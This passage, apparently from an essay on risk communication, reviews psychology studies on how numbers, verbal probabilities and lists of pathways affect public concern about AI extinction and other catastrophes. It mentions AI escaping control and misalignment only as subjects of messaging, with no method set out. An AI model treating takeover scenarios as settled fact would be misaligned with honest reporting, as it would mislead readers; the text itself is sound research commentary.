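The effects are in standard deviations. The vitamin example probably resembles a real risk report most closely, because it had many small parts and no stated total. In that example, most of the effect remained even with the chart.

According to support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people usually judge an event more likely when somebody spells out the ways it could happen. For example, death from natural causes seems more probable if the question mentions heart disease and cancer. But in the six studies in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that spelling out the details often made an event seem less likely, especially if people would have thought of those details anyway. The extra detail made the event harder to take in, and people treated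 that difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable.

These results may differ because a list helps when it reminds people of something they overlooked, but hurts when it only gives them more to process or a row of small numbers. Most people have probably never thought of the specific ways an AI system might escape control, so a list of pathways might increase their concern. If the list put 0.5% beside each of eight pathways, they might remember the 0.5% rather than the 4% total. Assessors can guard against this by stating the total first and repeating it after the parts.

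### Words for small chances

Replacing numbers with words, as critics of numbers sometimes suggest, also changes how people judge risk. In *Getting Lost In The "Realm Of Possibility"*, LaCour, Serra and colleagues (2023) tested different ways of describing rare events on 3,207 people who had to make a decision. Phrases that placed an event in the "realm of possibility" made it seem substantially riskier than the other formats did, and words in general made events seem riskier than numbers did. With the "1 in X" format, people treated the danger as smaller when its real probability was higher, and they may have been reacting to the size of X.

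This may be consistent with the military experiment, even though numbers made people more cautious there. Almost any word for a 0.1% chance will suggest a higher probability, whereas calling a 35% chance "unlikely" will suggest a lower one. So a forecaster who puts human extinction from AI at 0.1% would alarm people more by calling it "possible", while one who puts it at 35% would alarm them more by giving the number.

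Word choice matters too. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) report eight experiments with 4,150 people in Britain. Participants in one experiment took both "unlikely" and "a small possibility" to mean roughly 20%. But when they completed a sentence about why a flood was "unlikely", 97% chose a reason why it wouldn't happen, compared with only 20% when there was "a small possibility" of a flood.

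The word "unlikely" also made scientists seem more divided. In a sample of 802 people, those who read that warming of 3°C was "unlikely" estimated on average that 42 out of 100 climate scientists would agree. The average was 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". The groups were about equally concerned, but in a later experiment with 873 people, "unlikely" lowered concern, so the evidence that this word weakens the will to act is mixed.

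Anthropic describes severe, undetected misalignment in its models as "very unlikely". If the climate results apply, this wording will lead readers to think of reasons the company is right. Anthropic may intend this, but a neutral assessor could write "a small probability" and add the range.

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale* (2018) proposes a third format, a graded scale. They considered probabilities problematic for existential risks, though people still need to communicate and rank such risks. Grades avoid false precision, but they can become as vague as words. Friedman and colleagues point out that the American government's tiers for terrorist threats, such as "elevated" and "imminent", have no clear equivalents in probability. A scale for AI would probably strengthen people's will to act more if each grade triggered a specific measure,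 though nobody seems to have tested that.

### Numbing and fear

A large loss can also weaken people's will to prevent it. The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that people feel less for each victim as the number grows, so a statistic about thousands of deaths may move them less than one person's story. In one experiment, people valued saving a given number of lives less when more people were in danger. Eight billion deaths would be the extreme case. But the death toll causes this numbing, so leaving out the probability would not prevent it.

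Sunstein described a different problem, probability neglect. When a bad outcome is vivid enough, people react to the outcome and largely ignore its odds. In one of his main examples, people would not pay much more to avoid a 99% chance of an electric shock than a 1% chance. Somebody who vividly imagines extinction might react in much the same way to a 1% risk and a 10% risk. If so, quantifying the risk would not weaken their resolve, but it would not help them choose a proportionate response either.

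*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people who learn the odds from repeated experience usually choose as if rare outcomes were even rarer than they are, though less so when those outcomes are also extreme. Most people's experience of AI consists of harmless conversations, and a stated probability of catastrophe might counteract the false comfort of never having seen one.

### Dividing money between catastrophes

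Even people who strongly want to prevent a catastrophe may misdirect their efforts. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters, any of which would end humanity. The aim was to survive all three, and the chance of that is the product of the chances of surviving each one.

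Because the chances of surviving separate disasters are multiplied together, a small reduction in the worst risk can improve the overall chance of survival more than a large reduction in a lesser one. Suppose there are only two disasters, and humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one and a 40% chance of surviving the other. Raising the first chance by five points, to 9%, makes the overall chance 0.09 × 0.40, or 3.6%. Raising the second by 40 points, to 80%, makes it only 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2%.

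Participants rightly gave more money to the disasters where it could help most. But they paid too little attention to how likely each disaster was and spread the money too evenly. Rewording the problem in terms of survival did not help, and neither did telling them the factor by which the money would multiply each chance. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the overall chance of survival.

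The mistake matters most when the chance of survival is low. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction and a pandemic has a 1% chance. Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point raises the overall chance of survival by 0.99 points, while cutting the pandemic risk by one point raises it by 0.80. If the AI risk is only 0.12%, cutting the pandemic risk by one point raises the chance of survival by about 1 point, and the AI risk is too small to cut by a full point. At the probabilities most forecasters give, the amount of risk each dollar removes matters most, and participants handled that fairly well. The experiment also assumed that the last dollar spent on preventing a disaster did as much good as the first. In practice later dollars usually do less, which is a reason to spread money more evenly.

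### What has been tested on AI extinction

These experiments used raids, infections, the climate and abstract disasters, so applying their findings to AI extinction is extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute did ask the public about AI extinction, and respondents' estimates were far lower when it changed the format and examples. But it measured people's beliefs, not their willingness to act.

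Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, came closer to measuring willingness. They wrote 18 short messages on six themes, including jobs, children and existential risk. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall, and those about children also ranked high. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

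This is reasonable evidence that extinction is a poor opening for a mass campaign, but it is of little use for judging the effect of numbers, because the study compared themes. A message can also come last in a forced ranking without putting people off. The respondents came from online survey panels, weighted to resemble the population, and they only had to choose between messages, not act on them. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, and they already believed that talk of extinction had failed to do so.

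Events have since complicated their case, because a probability evidently doesn't always calm people down. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% preceded the online panic of September 2026, the same month that fear of catastrophe shaped the agenda for Trump and Xi. We can't tell how much of the alarm came from the number and how much from the fact that a senior Anthropic researcher gave it.

The other study of AI extinction took place at a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, a physicist, raised objections. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the lecture for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies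 went ahead largely unimpeded.

61% of people didn't change their answer, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median moved from the band around 50% to the band around 70%. The share who strongly agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

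These people were not typical, since they had chosen to attend a lecture with an alarming title, and only 89 of about 180 completed both surveys in a way that allowed matching. There was no comparison group, the speaker was a co-author, and people may have felt pressure to agree with what they had just heard. The survey shows that people can put a number on extinction and still give its prevention high priority, but it can't show whether they would have cared more without the number, because everyone had to give one.

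Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply. They could tell one randomly chosen group that some experts think AI might cause human extinction, a second that experts put the chance at 0.4%, and a third that they put it at 10%. Participants would then choose whether to support a specific law and whether to spend ten minutes writing to a legislator about it. I expect the low number to weaken support and the high one to strengthen it, because people would replace whatever chance they had imagined on hearing "might" with the stated one. If so, whether a number weakens the will to act depends mostly on how large it is.
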